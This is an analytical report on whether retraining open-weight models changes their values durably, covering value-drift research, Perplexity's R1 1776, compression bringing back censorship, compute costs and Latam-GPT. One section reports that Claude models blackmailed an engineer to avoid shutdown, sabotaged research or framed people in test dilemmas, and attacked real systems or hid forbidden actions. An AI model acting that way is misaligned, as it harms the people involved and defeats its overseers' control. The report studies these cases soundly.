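An organisation that retrains a model usually wants a meaningful change of values. Such a change must hold across situations and not only on a list of questions, be coherent, and survive later training. Suppose a hospice teaches an assistant to respect a patient's refusal of treatment. The assistant should still respect it when the patient's son asks, when a nurse wants help with a letter, and when it works unattended on the records. The reasons it gives should agree with its answers. The change should also last if someone later trains the model on, say, the hospice's admission forms.

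A model's weights stay the same while people use it, so whether its retrained values last matters only when somebody trains it again. People often do this to adapt a model to a new task or language. The models in Open Character Training kept their trained characters when instructed to drop them, but nobody tested whether the characters would survive further training.

### Which stage sets the values

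Developers usually post-train a model in two steps, supervised fine-tuning and then preference optimization. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) measured models' opinions at regular intervals during both steps. They started with four models that had only been pretrained: Llama 3 models with 3 and 8 billion weights, and Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion.

The test had 550 questions, 50 on each of 11 topics such as abortion, immigration and the death penalty. The team selected them from prompts that people in 75 countries had written. A model answered each question five times in its own words, and OpenAI's GPT-4o estimated the probability that each answer supported the topic, opposed it or stayed neutral. For a topic T and a stance s, the model's value is the average

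v(T)ₛ = mean of p(s | x, y, T) over all questions x on the topic and all answers y.

The drift is the change in v(T)ₛ from the start of a training stage to its end. Two of the researchers checked 100 classifications by hand and agreed with 92 per cent of them. Labels from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro matched GPT-4o's in 93 per cent of 25,000 cases.

For supervised fine-tuning, the team used two popular datasets. WildChat supplied about 256,000 training examples from real conversations between people and OpenAI's older GPT-3.5 model. Alpaca supplied about 47,000, which another OpenAI model had generated from 175 human-written samples. Both datasets were made mainly to help models follow instructions, but training on them also changed the models' stances. On immigration, WildChat raised the smaller Llama's probability of a neutral answer by 38 percentage points, nearly reaching the peak within the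 first 9 per cent of training. Alpaca raised the probability of a neutral answer by only 1 point and that of a supportive answer by 15.

These shifts matched the stances in the training data. The team estimated that 72 per cent of the relevant WildChat examples were neutral and 67 per cent of Alpaca's were supportive. "Supportive" means in favour of whatever the topic was, including the death penalty, so Alpaca slanted more towards agreement than towards the left or right. Fine-tuning a model on Alpaca to make it more obedient will also change the opinions it expresses.

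This step took little computing. No example was longer than 2,048 tokens, so three passes through WildChat used at most 1.6 billion tokens. An 8-billion-parameter model therefore needed at most 7.5 × 10¹⁹ operations, using the rule of 6 × parameters × tokens. An H100 can perform about 990 trillion operations a second. At 40 per cent of that speed, the training takes about 53 GPU-hours, or less than seven hours on the team's eight H100s. Testing limited the team more than training did, and they kept to 50 questions per topic because of the cost of GPT-4o's judgements.

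### How much preference optimization adds

Next, the team trained the fine-tuned models on UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF, two common datasets with about 61,000 pairs of answers each. They compared three algorithms. Direct preference optimization (DPO) is the method used in Open Character Training. PPO trains a separate model to score answers, then trains the assistant to earn high scores. SimPO resembles DPO but does not compare the assistant with its earlier self. Bhatia and colleagues conclude that this stage causes little or no drift.

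The reported figures support a weaker claim, that preference optimization on common data moved stances less than WildChat did in the clearest case. Some of the movements were still too large to ignore. After training on UltraFeedback, the probability of a neutral answer fell by 5 to 24 points in all nine combinations of three topics and three algorithms. Support for action on climate change rose by 20 points with PPO and by 27 with SimPO, both larger than the increase in support for immigration after training on Alpaca.

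The team thinks the effect was smaller because the two answers in a typical pair take the same side and differ in length, tone or style. To test this, they had the 72-billion-weight Qwen2.5 write one supportive and one opposed answer to each of 9,453 prompts. When they marked the supportive answers as better, DPO raised the smaller Llama's support for immigration by 53 points. When they marked the opposed answers as better, the model moved only partway toward opposition, which did not become its main stance. SimPO raised support by 15 points, while PPO left it almost unchanged whichever answers the team marked as better.

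Bhatia and colleagues attribute these differences to the algorithms' formulas, but the training settings also differed. The learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the weights, was 20 times higher for DPO and 40 times higher for supervised fine-tuning than for PPO and SimPO. These settings follow common practice, so the results are a fair guide to what a typical retrainer would see, but they don't establish that preference optimization is inherently weak.

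Much larger models show a similar pattern. Google DeepMind's *SFT drives Gemini's safety properties* compared the finished Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash with versions that had received only supervised fine-tuning after pretraining. The two sets of models behaved very similarly on ethical dilemmas, refusals, cheating at programming tasks and 50,000 real user prompts. The researchers warn that other model families may differ, and their tests covered safety but not political or moral opinions.

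### Starting from a finished assistant

The developer of a finished assistant has already completed both steps before anyone downloads it. Bhatia and colleagues did not retrain such a model, but their results suggest that another round of preference optimization on an off-the-shelf dataset would leave many of the developer's values in place. A retrainer who wants different values needs examples that express them, or pairs of answers that clearly differ in the values they express.

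The DPO results also suggest that strengthening a stance the assistant already leans towards is easier than reversing it. But in the questionnaire experiment by Nie and colleagues, weakening a model's values worked much better than strengthening them. The easier direction may therefore depend on the method, and a retrainer would have to try both directions.

A more thorough option is to start from the pretrained version, which some developers publish alongside the assistant, and redo supervised fine-tuning. This lets the retrainer choose the examples that most influence the model's stances. But turning a pretrained model into a useful assistant takes a broad set of examples, and the convenient sources are logs and outputs of other companies' models. Every model that the team trained on WildChat, a set of such logs, picked up GPT-3.5's neutrality.

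Deleting the offending examples may not solve this problem. Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail* describes attempts to rid Gemini of unwanted traits, including negative emotion and confusion about the date, by filtering its fine-tuning data, which often worked surprisingly poorly. Neither option lets the retrainer choose what the model learned in pretraining. To do that, a developer has to train a model from scratch, as the makers of the Swiss model Apertus did.

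### The pull of pretraining

Pretraining may also affect how long a later change lasts. In *Language Models Resist Alignment*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue that further training easily pushes a fine-tuned model back towards its pretrained behaviour. They compare this to a spring and call it elasticity.

One of their experiments compared training a model back toward an earlier state with training it forward toward a later one. They fine-tuned three Llama models on three datasets and saved three copies of each model along the way. They then trained later copies on the answers of earlier ones, and earlier copies on the answers of later ones. In all 27 comparisons, the training loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts the text, was lower when training backward. Some gaps were large, such as 0.227 against 0.323 for Llama 3 8B on Alpaca, while others were negligible, such as 0.1719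 against 0.1721. The two directions also used different texts, so the loss may have been lower because the earlier copies' answers were easier to predict.

A second experiment is closer to what a retrainer would face. The team trained Gemma 2B and Llama 2 7B on 1,000 to 10,000 examples of safe answers, and then on 100 to 2,000 unsafe ones. The models that had seen more safe examples started out safer, but they deteriorated faster and ended up less safe. Training on positive and then negative film reviews had the same effect. In both tasks the decline was steep at first, which the team calls rebound, and then levelled off, which the team interprets as the model nearing its pretrained behaviour.

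Rebound grew with the size of the model. Among Qwen models with 0.5, 4 and 7 billion weights, the larger ones fell faster at the start. Rebound also grew with the amount of pretraining. The team tested this by comparing copies of a small model, TinyLlama, that its developers had saved after 2, 2.5 and 3 trillion tokens.

Ji and colleagues offer a mathematical explanation, which treats a language model as a program that compresses its training data. Let D₁ be the pretraining data, D₂ the smaller fine-tuning dataset, and D₃ a still smaller dataset that someone adds later. As D₃ grows, the model compresses both older datasets less well. If γ₁ and γ₂ measure how poorly it compresses D₁ and D₂, and l is the size of D₃ relative to D₂, then

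dγ₂/dl = Θ( k · dγ₁/dl ), where k = |D₁| / |D₂|.

Θ means that the two sides are equal up to a constant factor, so the damage to fine-tuning grows roughly k times as fast as the damage to pretraining. For the Llama model in Open Character Training, k would be about a million. The derivation assumes a particular distribution of the data and ignores the order in which the model saw the datasets. It offers a reason for fine-tuning to be fragile, but the ratio is not a forecast.

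Elasticity makes the original developer's fine-tuning easier for a retrainer to undo, but a few hundred contrary examples could undo the retrainer's work as well. The experiments used later training that directly opposed the earlier training, so they don't show what an ordinary update would do. Ji and colleagues cite earlier research, though, in which harmless fine-tuning data weakened a model's safety training. If rebound kept growing with model size, the most capable open models would be the hardest to change lastingly, whatever their owner's budget. But the largest model in the size comparison had 7 billion weights, which is too small to show whether the trend continues in the most capable models.

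### Changes that nobody intended

Retraining can also change, or appear to change, opinions that the trainer never meant to touch. In *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test*, Kamal, Prakash and colleagues (2025) studied a popular questionnaire that uses 62 statements to produce an economic and a social score. They fine-tuned four small models on eight datasets, one of political text and one of neutral text for each of four tasks, such as summarising or answering questions. They then ran 2,693 complete tests with varied wordings and settings.

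There were 32 comparisons for each kind of text, covering four models, four tasks and two scores. Scores shifted significantly in 26 of them after neutral training and in 24 after political training. Rewording the instructions also changed many scores. Because of this, Kamal and colleagues doubt that such questionnaires measure political bias in models at all. The training may have changed the models' opinions, or only how they handle multiple-choice questions.

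A change in a model's score after retraining is poor evidence that the retrainer's chosen examples caused it. A better experiment would also train a second copy of the model on unrelated text for the same length of time, and measure the effect as the difference between the two copies' scores.

Even narrower datasets produced stranger results. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (Terry, 2026) used LoRA to train two versions of Qwen2.5 32B only on questions about the model's favourite sports team. One version learned 99 answers naming teams from the American South, and the other 98 naming teams from coastal states. Terry expected the Southern version to become more conservative and the coastal one more liberal.

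The two retrained versions changed in much the same way and in no clear partisan direction. Terry asked for ratings from 0 to 9 on nine political questions. On eight of them, the original model had put more than 95 per cent of its probability on a single digit, while the retrained versions spread theirs widely. Both sometimes rated their support for gay marriage at 1, where the original almost always chose 9. Both often gave ICE, the US immigration enforcement agency, a 0, where the original gave it a 5. They supported gun rights more than the original did but also supported abortion.

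The explanations often did not clarify the ratings. When asked why it had given gay marriage a 1, the Southern version sometimes defended the rating and sometimes said it should have been a 9. In one case it explained the 1 by writing "Marriage equality is a basic human right". Some of the coastal version's replies were gibberish.

Terry suggests that the training may have taught the model to voice opinions where it used to decline, or may have damaged its ability to answer consistently. A comparison model trained on favourite colours would have helped to show whether the effect depended on sport. The result is still a warning, because a developer who checked only the sports answers would have judged the training a success. Unlike the questionnaire data of Nie and colleagues, Terry's data included nothing to keep the model's other opinions from changing.

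### A well-funded lab's experience

Anthropic has far more staff and computing power than these research teams, but it has also struggled to make values carry over to new situations. In 2025 it reported that its Claude 4 models and other companies' models sometimes behaved badly in fictional dilemmas, for instance by blackmailing an engineer to avoid a shutdown. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) traced Claude's failures mainly to a gap in its safety training, nearly all of which was chat, while in the dilemmas the model acted on its own with software tools. They think Claude fell back on what it had learned in pretraining about how AIs behave in stories. Consistent with this, it misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

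The obvious remedy was to train Claude Sonnet 4, a model already trained as an assistant, on similar dilemmas in which the assistant behaved well. The table compares this dataset with others. The rates are averages over three tests in which the model could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime.

| Further training | Tokens | Rate of misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
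| Similar dilemmas, good conduct | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, good conduct with ethical reasoning | about 29 million | about 3% |
| The same, with more examples | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users facing ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

Training on thousands of examples of the right action in situations close to the test had little effect, but adding the reasons for the action helped much more. The most efficient dataset was the least similar to the test. In it, a user faced the dilemma and the assistant only gave advice. This dataset matched the best result with 1/28 of the text. It also gave the best results on a separate automated audit of misbehaviour, where training on test-like dilemmas had helped less.

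The quality of the answers accounted for most of the drop in misbehaviour. Claude drafted each piece of advice, then rewrote it while consulting the relevant part of Anthropic's constitution. When the team skipped the rewriting, misbehaviour rose to 19 per cent, almost as high as with no further training.

Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories of AIs behaving admirably. Training on a large set of both reduced the rate of blackmail in one experiment from 65 to 19 per cent. The benefit of the constitutional documents lasted through later reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks and is rewarded for good results. This is encouraging evidence that the effect can survive further training, but the later training also aimed at harmlessness and so supported the same behaviour. The finding is compatible with that of Ji and colleagues,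 whose later training worked against the earlier training.

After training on the documents, models still answered differently when asked what Claude thinks and when asked what "you" think. Claude Opus 4.5, a later model, showed the same inconsistency even though its misbehaviour on the original dilemmas had fallen to zero. The team does not fully understand why its methods work, and the evaluations are Anthropic's own.

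Anthropic's assessment was still cautious seven months later, when Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey's team, which studies the computations inside Anthropic's models, has been investigating incidents in which Claude attacked real computer systems or tried to hide forbidden actions.

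Lindsey adds that newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so what they write may reveal less about why they acted. The team therefore puts more effort into inspecting the model's internal activity. This takes specialised skill, but anyone with a model's weights can attempt it, whereas customers of a closed model generally cannot.

### Better data or more processors

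These findings complicate the sceptics' claim that only rich firms and states can make deep changes. Anthropic's spending did not reliably produce deep changes, and its most efficient dataset had only three million tokens, about a fifth of what Open Character Training used for each character. An A100 could train an 8-billion-weight model on that much text in less than half an hour. A small team could afford to copy the method, although nobody has shown that it works as well on small open models, or for values that a model's original developer did not already favour.

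Advocates of open weights also have little reason to be reassured. Someone who downloads a model and trains it over a weekend can expect different answers, but has no assurance that the change will extend to situations outside the training data. Anthropic found its training method by trying many versions of the data and testing each on situations the training had not covered. A rich developer's advantage is largely that it can make more of these attempts and judge them better.

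AI systems may reduce that advantage. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, had agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 search the literature, devise training methods and test them. Each attempt trained a model for about 30 minutes on one H200, a successor to the H100. The best methods significantly reduced ten failures, including deception and flattery. They also worked on tests the agents had not used and on models up to 4.7 times larger. Twenty-eight experienced researchers, with up to eight hours each, produced weaker methods.

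Chen and colleagues chose failures that public benchmarks already measured, because the agents needed a score they could try to raise. No public benchmark measures how well an assistant weighs a dying patient's wishes against the family's. The hospice would have to write one, and its nurses and patients may be better able to do that than an AI company.

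## R1 1776, a company's retraining of a very large model

In February 2025 Perplexity, an American company that runs an AI search engine, released R1 1776, a retrained copy of the Chinese model DeepSeek R1. Perplexity wanted to change how R1 handles subjects that the Chinese government censors. The 1776 in the name is the year of the American Declaration of Independence. R1 is a reasoning model, which writes out its working before it answers. It performed nearly as well as OpenAI's leading reasoning models at much lower cost. It has 671 billion weights, more than 80 times as many as the Llama model in Open Character Training.

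### What DeepSeek had trained into R1

*Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) describes two ways DeepSeek controls R1's political answers. The company trained the model to avoid certain subjects or follow the official line on them, and its own app has filters that interrupt or overwrite answers. People who download R1 don't get the filters, but they do get the trained behaviour because it is in the weights.

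In *R1dacted*, Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) collected 10,030 English questions that R1 censored, leaving out any that one of three other models flagged as harmful. R1 openly refused only 2.7 per cent of them. It gave the rest a stock answer favourable to China, without reasoning first. eWeek describes a typical case. When asked how Taiwan's independence might affect Nvidia's share price, R1 restated China's claim to Taiwan, while R1 1776 discussed export bans, tariffs and other financial risks.

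R1 contained more information on these subjects than its answers suggested. When Naseh and colleagues asked it to summarise or translate articles about them, they saw no censorship. Perplexity therefore had to bring out information that was largely in the model already, which is probably easier than teaching it a judgement it lacks. Not every Chinese developer trained its models to censor these subjects. Alibaba's QwQ-32B, run on the researchers' own machines, refused only 13 of the 10,030 questions.

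### What Perplexity needed

Human experts listed about 300 topics that are censored in China. According to *DeepSeek-R1 Uncensored*, the team then built a classifier, a program that recognises text on those topics in several languages, and used it to collect about 40,000 prompts. The Decoder's *Perplexity AI removes Chinese censorship from Deepseek R1* reports that these were users' prompts that had triggered censored responses. A company with a popular search engine has a steady supply of such prompts, which a charity or university department usually lacks.

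Each prompt also needed a good answer, with the reasoning that led to it. Perplexity reported that finding these was one of the hardest parts of the work, and it has not disclosed exactly where they came from. People may have written them, another company's model may have generated them, or Perplexity may have combined the two. The omission is serious because the 40,000 answers determine what R1 1776 learned to say about Taiwan or Tibet, while the list of topics only determines when the new answers apply.

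The team retrained the model with NeMo 2.0, Nvidia's software for training large models. They tested the result on more than 1,000 examples in several languages, with human annotators and AI judges looking for evasive or sanitised replies. They also ran mathematics and reasoning benchmarks, and R1 1776 performed as well as R1. Perplexity's *R1 1776*, the model's page on Hugging Face, gives no figures for hardware, training time, staff or cost.

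Two academic teams have since done parts of this work with far fewer resources. Naseh and colleagues took their topics from 1,965 articles rather than from a panel of experts. Censors had removed the articles from the Chinese internet, and China Digital Times, an independent media organisation, had archived them. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote some of the questions, and the team found most of the others in public collections of Twitter and Reddit posts.

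Rager, Wendler and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*, automated the search for topics a model refuses to discuss. Their program starts the model's reply with the opening of a list of forbidden topics, lets the model complete the list, and then checks whether the model refuses requests about each item. On Tulu 3 8B, whose developers had published the safety training data, the program recovered 83 per cent of the 36 topics in that data, compared with 77 per cent from simply asking the model for its forbidden topics. On R1's smaller relative, asking revealed almost none of the political topics, while the program found a long list.

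Naseh and colleagues did not attempt the retraining, which they call "beyond the scope of academic-scale resources" for a model of about 700 billion parameters. Instead, they offer a way to bypass the censorship with a prompt.

### Did the new answers hold up?

Outside tests support Perplexity on refusals. Naseh and colleagues put all 10,030 questions to R1 1776 through Perplexity's API, which lets other programs use the hosted model, and found no refusals or stock answers. Microsoft, which released a competing version of R1 called MAI-DS-R1, tested both models on 3,300 prompts in 11 languages. It reports in *MAI-DS-R1* that its model answered 99.3 per cent of the prompts and that R1 1776 matched it.

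The accuracy of the answers is less certain. Naseh and colleagues compared R1 1776's replies to 600 of their questions with those the original R1 gave after they had bypassed its censorship. Two AI judges, GPT-4.1 and OpenAI's o3, rated the original's reply more accurate in 58 per cent and 62.5 per cent of cases, respectively. In one answer, R1 1776 described the Chinese dissident Qin Yongmin as a student leader in the 1989 Tiananmen protests and a co-author of Charter 08, a manifesto for democracy. According to GPT-4.1, Qin was not a student leader and only signed the manifesto.

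With 600 questions, neither percentage is likely to be due to chance. But the judges had to pick a winner even when two answers were almost equally good, so the percentages do not measure how much better the winning answers were. The team also had an interest in showing that its own method did better than retraining. The safest reading is that R1 1776 learned to answer freely without becoming better informed, and that counting refusals could not have revealed its mistakes.

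The team's test of bias is harder to accept. They chose OpenAI's o3-mini-high as a relatively unbiased reference, and GPT-4.1 judged the original R1's replies closer to that model's in 70 per cent of cases. This mainly measures which model sounds more like an OpenAI model. A Taiwanese historian and a mainland Chinese historian might both reject o3-mini-high's replies as a reference.

Microsoft trained its model on about 350,000 examples of its own in several languages and 110,000 on safety and refusals from the published Tulu 3 dataset, more than 11 times Perplexity's total. The two models still answered the same share of blocked questions, but Microsoft's scored higher for relevance and, on a separate test of 320 requests, produced less harmful content.

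Microsoft also found that R1 1776 had become significantly worse at mathematics problems in Chinese, although Perplexity had reported no loss of reasoning ability. Microsoft was promoting its own model, but mathematics problems have fixed answers, so scoring them depends less on a judge's preferences. Anyone who tests a retrained model's mathematics only in English could miss such a loss.

### When compression brings the old answers back

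More worryingly, Rager and colleagues found that a smaller version of R1 1776 refused some political topics once it was compressed. This version has 70 billion weights and is based on a Llama model that learned to reason from R1's outputs. At its full 16-bit precision, the retrained model refused none of the political topics that the researchers' program found. At 8 bits per weight, it refused ten groups of topics, including human rights, Covid-19 and the Chinese political system. Asked to explain Tiananmen Square in 1989, the compressed model skipped its reasoning and refused, much as R1 did.

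Paying customers had also been getting these refusals, from a model sold as free of censorship. Rager and colleagues saw similar censorship in Perplexity's API, and an engineer at the company confirmed that the API was serving a compressed version of the model, although Perplexity had evaluated the uncompressed one. The company had fixed this by 8 April 2025.

Rounding is a likely cause. Eight bits can represent only 256 values, so compression moves each weight to the nearest one available. Fine-tuning often changes weights very slightly, and a weight that moved by less than the gap between two neighbouring values may round to the same value as the original weight. Losing many small changes in this way could weaken a newly trained behaviour while leaving general ability almost intact. Rager and colleagues did not test this explanation.

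Compression is a common way to run very large models on limited hardware. *Reading Between the Dots* (2026), a study of hidden computation in language models, used copies of DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 at 4 bits per weight because the full versions did not fit in the available memory. Hugging Face lists 12 compressed versions of the large R1 1776. A school or clinic that downloads one of them cannot assume that Perplexity's test results still apply, and it may have to repeat the tests itself.

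### How many processors?

The number of operations that Perplexity's training required was probably modest. R1 is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its weights for each token. DeepSeek-V3, which has the same design, uses about 37 billion of its 671 billion. Suppose that Perplexity's examples averaged 2,000 tokens and that the model went through them once. By the rule of 6 × parameters × tokens, counting only the weights in use, training took

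6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (8 × 10⁷) ≈ 1.8 × 10¹⁹ operations.

This is about a quarter of the upper estimate for the 8-billion-weight model that Bhatia and colleagues trained on WildChat. An H200 computes as fast as an H100 but has 141 gigabytes of memory. The run would take about 50 GPU-hours even at a tenth of the H200's top speed, which allows for the time lost coordinating many processors.

Memory is a much bigger obstacle. Different tokens use different weights, so all 671 billion have to be loaded. At one byte each, they take up 671 gigabytes, which fits on five H200s. Perplexity published R1 1776 at two bytes per weight, so that version needs ten.

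Full fine-tuning commonly needs about 16 bytes per weight. Two hold the weight itself, two hold the direction of the next step, four hold a more precise copy of the weight, and eight hold two running averages of earlier steps. For R1 this comes to

(671 × 10⁹) × 16 ≈ 10.7 × 10¹² bytes,

or 10.7 terabytes. Dividing by 141 gigabytes gives 76.1, so the job needs 77 processors before it has any working memory for the text being processed. The earlier figure of 3.25 terabytes for Llama 3.1 405B assumed only about eight bytes per weight. With that leaner method, R1 would need 39 processors.

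LoRA avoids most of this because it needs the extra bytes only for the small add-on it trains. If the model has N weights, each frozen weight takes b bytes, and the add-on has a fraction f as many parameters as the model, the memory required is roughly

N × (b + 16f).

The table applies these rules to R1 and to Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) gives the model's size as 2.8 trillion parameters. The LoRA rows assume an add-on that is 1 per cent of the model's size. All the figures are minimums because they exclude working memory.

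| | R1 or R1 1776 | H200s | Kimi K3 | H200s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loading at 4 bits per weight | 0.34 TB | 3 | 1.4 TB | 10 |
| Loading at 8 bits | 0.67 TB | 5 | 2.8 TB | 20 |
| Loading at 16 bits | 1.34 TB | 10 | 5.6 TB | 40 |
| LoRA on 4-bit weights | 0.44 TB | 4 | 1.85 TB | 14 |
| LoRA on 8-bit weights | 0.78 TB | 6 | 3.25 TB | 24 |
| Full fine-tuning | 10.7 TB | 77 | 44.8 TB | 318 |

Using LoRA on 4-bit weights cuts the minimum number of processors from 77 to four for R1, and from 318 to 14 for Kimi K3. Real projects need more than these minimums. Moonshot AI recommends at least 64 processors linked by fast connections just to run Kimi K3, without training it.

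### A real run on Kimi K3

LMSYS's *SGLang and Miles Add Day-0 Support for Kimi K3* (2026) describes LoRA training of the model on 64 GB300s, newer Nvidia processors with about twice the memory of an H200. The run used reinforcement learning, so the machines had to hold one copy of the model for generating answers and another for training. On each processor, the generating copy used up to 225 gibibytes of memory and the training copy about 155, but only 277 were available. The engineers therefore had to free memory used by each copy while the other was running.

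After 12 hours, or 768 GPU-hours, the model's score on a mathematics competition had risen from 13 to 23 correct answers out of 30. At an assumed rental price of $5 per GPU-hour, the run would have cost $3,840. Full fine-tuning would have needed at least 151 of the same GPUs just to have enough memory.

The run shows that LoRA can substantially change what a very large model does. It doesn't show that LoRA matches full fine-tuning, because LMSYS didn't fully fine-tune a copy for comparison. Still, an add-on 1 per cent the size of R1 would have ample capacity for a dataset like Perplexity's. It would contain 6.7 billion adjustable numbers, or about 84 for each of the assumed 80 million tokens. A much larger dataset, such as the raw text used to teach a new language, could strain that capacity.

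The engineers also dealt with the problem Perplexity had encountered. They left Kimi K3's compressed weights unchanged and computed the LoRA add-on separately at 16-bit precision, so rounding did not erase what the model had learned. Throughout the run, they compared the probabilities from the training copy with those from the copy that generated the answers. This approach should also help preserve a change in values, although LMSYS tested it only on mathematics.

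Renting also weakens the claim that such work is out of a university's reach. Eighty H200s, enough for full fine-tuning of R1 with a little memory to spare, would cost $5,760 to rent for a day at an assumed $3 an hour each. Buying them would cost at least $2 million, based on the $25,000 that Solaiman and colleagues quoted for the older H100. The rental figure leaves out failed attempts and the wages of engineers who can make 80 processors work as one machine. A department with enough money for one run might still lack those engineers.

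### Paying someone else to run the machines

Hosted fine-tuning services can provide both the hardware and the engineering work needed to retrain a model. In October 2025, the American AI company Thinking Machines launched Tinker, a service for training open-weight models. The customer writes a short program that specifies the data and the method. Tinker handles scheduling, allocates processors and saves the results, according to InfoQ's *Thinking Machines Releases Tinker API for Flexible Model Fine-Tuning* (2025). The customer can switch from a small model to a very large one by changing one line of the program.

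Sacra's *Thinking Machines* reports that the service uses LoRA and runs on the company's own machines, and lists Qwen3, Llama 3, GPT-OSS, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Kimi K2 among the models on offer. Thinking Machines' *Tinker* announced that when the company opened the service to everyone, it added Kimi K2 Thinking, which has a trillion parameters and was then the service's largest model.

Customers already use Tinker to train models of R1's size. Thinking Machines gives the example of Monoid Labs, which taught DeepSeek-V3.1 to forecast real events. On 100 questions whose outcomes were known, the trained model's error was about 34 per cent lower than the original's. Forecasting is a skill, and improvement in it is much easier to measure than a change in values, but the same service could train a model on data like Perplexity's.

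In July 2026 Tinker's price for training Qwen3 8B was due to rise from $0.40 to $0.44 per million tokens, according to Huynh (2026), in *Tinker Model Pricing*, published by the cloud company Beam. At the higher rate, training on 80 million tokens costs about $35. If a very large model cost ten times as much per token, the same training would cost $352. Generating answers and testing the model cost extra. Huynh finds Tinker cheap for large mixture-of-experts models and for occasional experiments, but two to four times as expensive as renting processors directly for small models.

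For a small organisation, this removes most of the hardware barrier and part of the expertise barrier. It also makes Thinking Machines a gatekeeper. The company decides which models to offer, as its *Model Lineup* shows, and sets the prices. Customers have to send their examples to its machines, which a tribal council or a hospital might refuse to do. The company also recommends that most customers start from a model that has already had post-training, which is convenient but leaves the original developer's values as the starting point.

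Customers can leave Thinking Machines more easily than they could leave a hosted service for fine-tuning a closed model. Sacra notes that they can download what they have trained. Because the base model's weights are public, a customer can take the add-on to another host or run it on its own machines. If Thinking Machines closed a customer's account, it could not take back a retrained model the customer had already downloaded.

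That freedom depends on other hosts being willing and allowed to run the model. R1 1776 has the permissive MIT licence, but Kimi K3's licence has more conditions. Anyone may fine-tune Kimi K3, but a business that sells access to models or fine-tuning, and whose group earns more than $20 million in a year, must reach a separate agreement with Moonshot AI before any commercial use. Internal use is exempt. A small charity needs no permission, but the large cloud company it would pay to train or run the model probably does.

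A host may also lose interest in a model. According to OpenRouter's *MAI DS R1*, no provider on its marketplace for hosted models has served Microsoft's version of R1 since 12 December 2025. The weights are still available, but anyone who wants to use them now needs at least five H200s or a more heavily compressed copy.

### Agents in place of experts

AI agents could take over some of the remaining expert work. The agents Chen and colleagues tested devised better training methods than experienced researchers did. A team with a clear goal and a good test could let such agents choose the data mix, training method and settings, without needing a specialist for each.

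Censorship looks well suited to this approach because a program can count refusals and stock answers, but that count misses errors in other answers. R1 1776 would have scored perfectly on the 10,030 questions despite errors like the one about Qin Yongmin. Agents could raise the score without correcting such errors. They replace much of the knowledge of how to train a model but little of the knowledge of what it should say, so someone who knows the history would still have to write a better test or check the answers.

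Chen and colleagues' agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8, a closed model from Anthropic. A retrainer who relies on it becomes dependent on Anthropic, perhaps while building an assistant with values Anthropic would not have chosen. Anthropic could refuse the work, change its terms or retire the model.

Open-weight agents may offer a way round this. PostTrainBench measures how well AI agents can post-train other models. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* reports a score of 36.6 for its model, against 34.1 for Claude Opus 4.8 and 41.4 for the newer Claude Fable 5. The Kimi K3 and Opus scores were measured on different types of processor, so the small gap means little. An open model can evidently do this work about as well as the one Chen and colleagues used. Few retrainers could run Kimi K3 themselves, though, so most would have to pay Moonshot AI or another host.

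Moonshot AI warns that Kimi K3 may make unexpected decisions on a user's behalf when the user's intent is ambiguous, and it advises customers to set explicit limits. Instructions about values are often ambiguous. If a retrainer asks Kimi K3 to make an assistant fair about Taiwan, Kimi K3 may decide for itself what counts as fair, and thousands of training examples could reflect that decision before anyone reads them.

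## Latam-GPT and governments that build on a foreign open model

Perplexity retrained R1 to answer questions on about 300 censored topics. Governments that adapt an open model usually want something broader, such as an assistant that works in their citizens' language and answers questions about their country accurately, so they train on far more text. Chile's National Center for Artificial Intelligence (CENIA) built Latam-GPT this way with partners across Latin America, starting from Meta's Llama 3.1 70B.

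### The partners and their text

Chile's science ministry supported Latam-GPT, and about 60 AI specialists worked on it, according to Marca Chile (2026), the country's promotional site. Euronews (2026) reports $550,000 in funding, most of it from CAF, a regional development bank. The team developed the first version on Amazon's cloud and planned to train later ones on a supercomputer costing nearly $5 million at the University of Tarapacá, in northern Chile. CAF, CENIA, the Chilean government, Amazon Web Services and Data Observatory presented the model on 10 February 2026, according to Access Partnership's *Launch of the First Open Large Language Model for Latin America* (2026).

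According to the model's documentation, *Llama-3.1-70B-LatamGPT-SFT-1.0* (LatamGPT Team, 2026), the project gathered about 297 billion tokens of training data covering 20 countries, through an alliance of more than 75 institutions. The subjects include Indigenous peoples, food, dialects, politics, economics and medicine. *Latam GPT* (Florez, 2026), a presentation by the head of the pretraining team, explains that ordinary web data was not enough because Latin American names and dialect words are so rare in it that a model learns little about them. The team therefore sought text from universities, national libraries and congresses, much of which web crawlers had never collected, and added synthetic text.

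The team started from the pretrained version of Llama, without Meta's post-training. It continued pretraining on 240 billion tokens of mixed text and then on 60 billion tokens of higher-quality text and question-and-answer material. Finally, it did supervised fine-tuning. CENIA published the weights on 1 June 2026, under Meta's licence for Llama 3.1.

### Six days or five weeks

By the rule of 6 × parameters × tokens, continued pretraining took

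6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (3 × 10¹¹) ≈ 1.26 × 10²³ operations.

This is about 7,000 times the estimate for R1 1776, but only 2 per cent of the compute Meta used to pretrain the same model on 15 trillion tokens. Even a project with partners in 20 countries is therefore far below the European Commission's threshold for treating a modifier as a new provider, which is one third of the original compute.

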